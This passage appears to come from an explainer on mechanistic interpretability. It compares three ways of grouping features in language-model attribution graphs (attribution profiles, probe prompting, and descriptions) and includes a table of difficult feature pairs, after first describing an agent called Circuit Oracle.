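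*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a language-model agent that answers questions about a model by following connections through its attribution graph. On three safety-related tasks, it did about as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. An agent like this can look for the features relevant to each question instead of producing a single diagram for every reader. But its answer still depends on which features it treats as the same, and that choice may be harder to check than labelled groups in a diagram.

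### What makes two features the same?

The automatic methods can disagree because they look for different kinds of similarity. *ADAG* groups features that depend on the same words and promote the same answers. Probe prompting groups features that have the same role and name after a few related prompts, while Patel and colleagues' method groups features with similar meanings across ordinary text. The table shows what each would probably do with some difficult pairs:

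| Pair of features | Attribution profiles | Probe prompting | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dallas feature and the Texas feature it activates | May merge them | Separates them | Separates them |
| Two Texas features with opposite effects on "Austin" | Separates them | Merges them | May merge them |
| A Michael Jordan feature and the mixed "synergy" feature | Merges them if their effects match | Merges them if no probe mentions "synergy" | Probably separates them |
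| A 6+9 feature and a 7+8 feature | Can't compare them on one problem | Depends on which sums the probes include | Merges them if both seem to be about digits |

None of the three is best in every row. Attributions show most directly what a feature contributes on the prompt, but they can lose the order of the steps. Probes separate the steps better, as long as someone thinks of the right variations. Descriptions draw on the widest range of text and need no new measurements, but they are furthest from the computation the diagram is supposed to explain.

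Researchers could run all three on the same graph and use the disagreements to decide what to test. For example, if two features have the same description but opposite attribution profiles, steering them separately would show whether the "Texas" box needs to be split.
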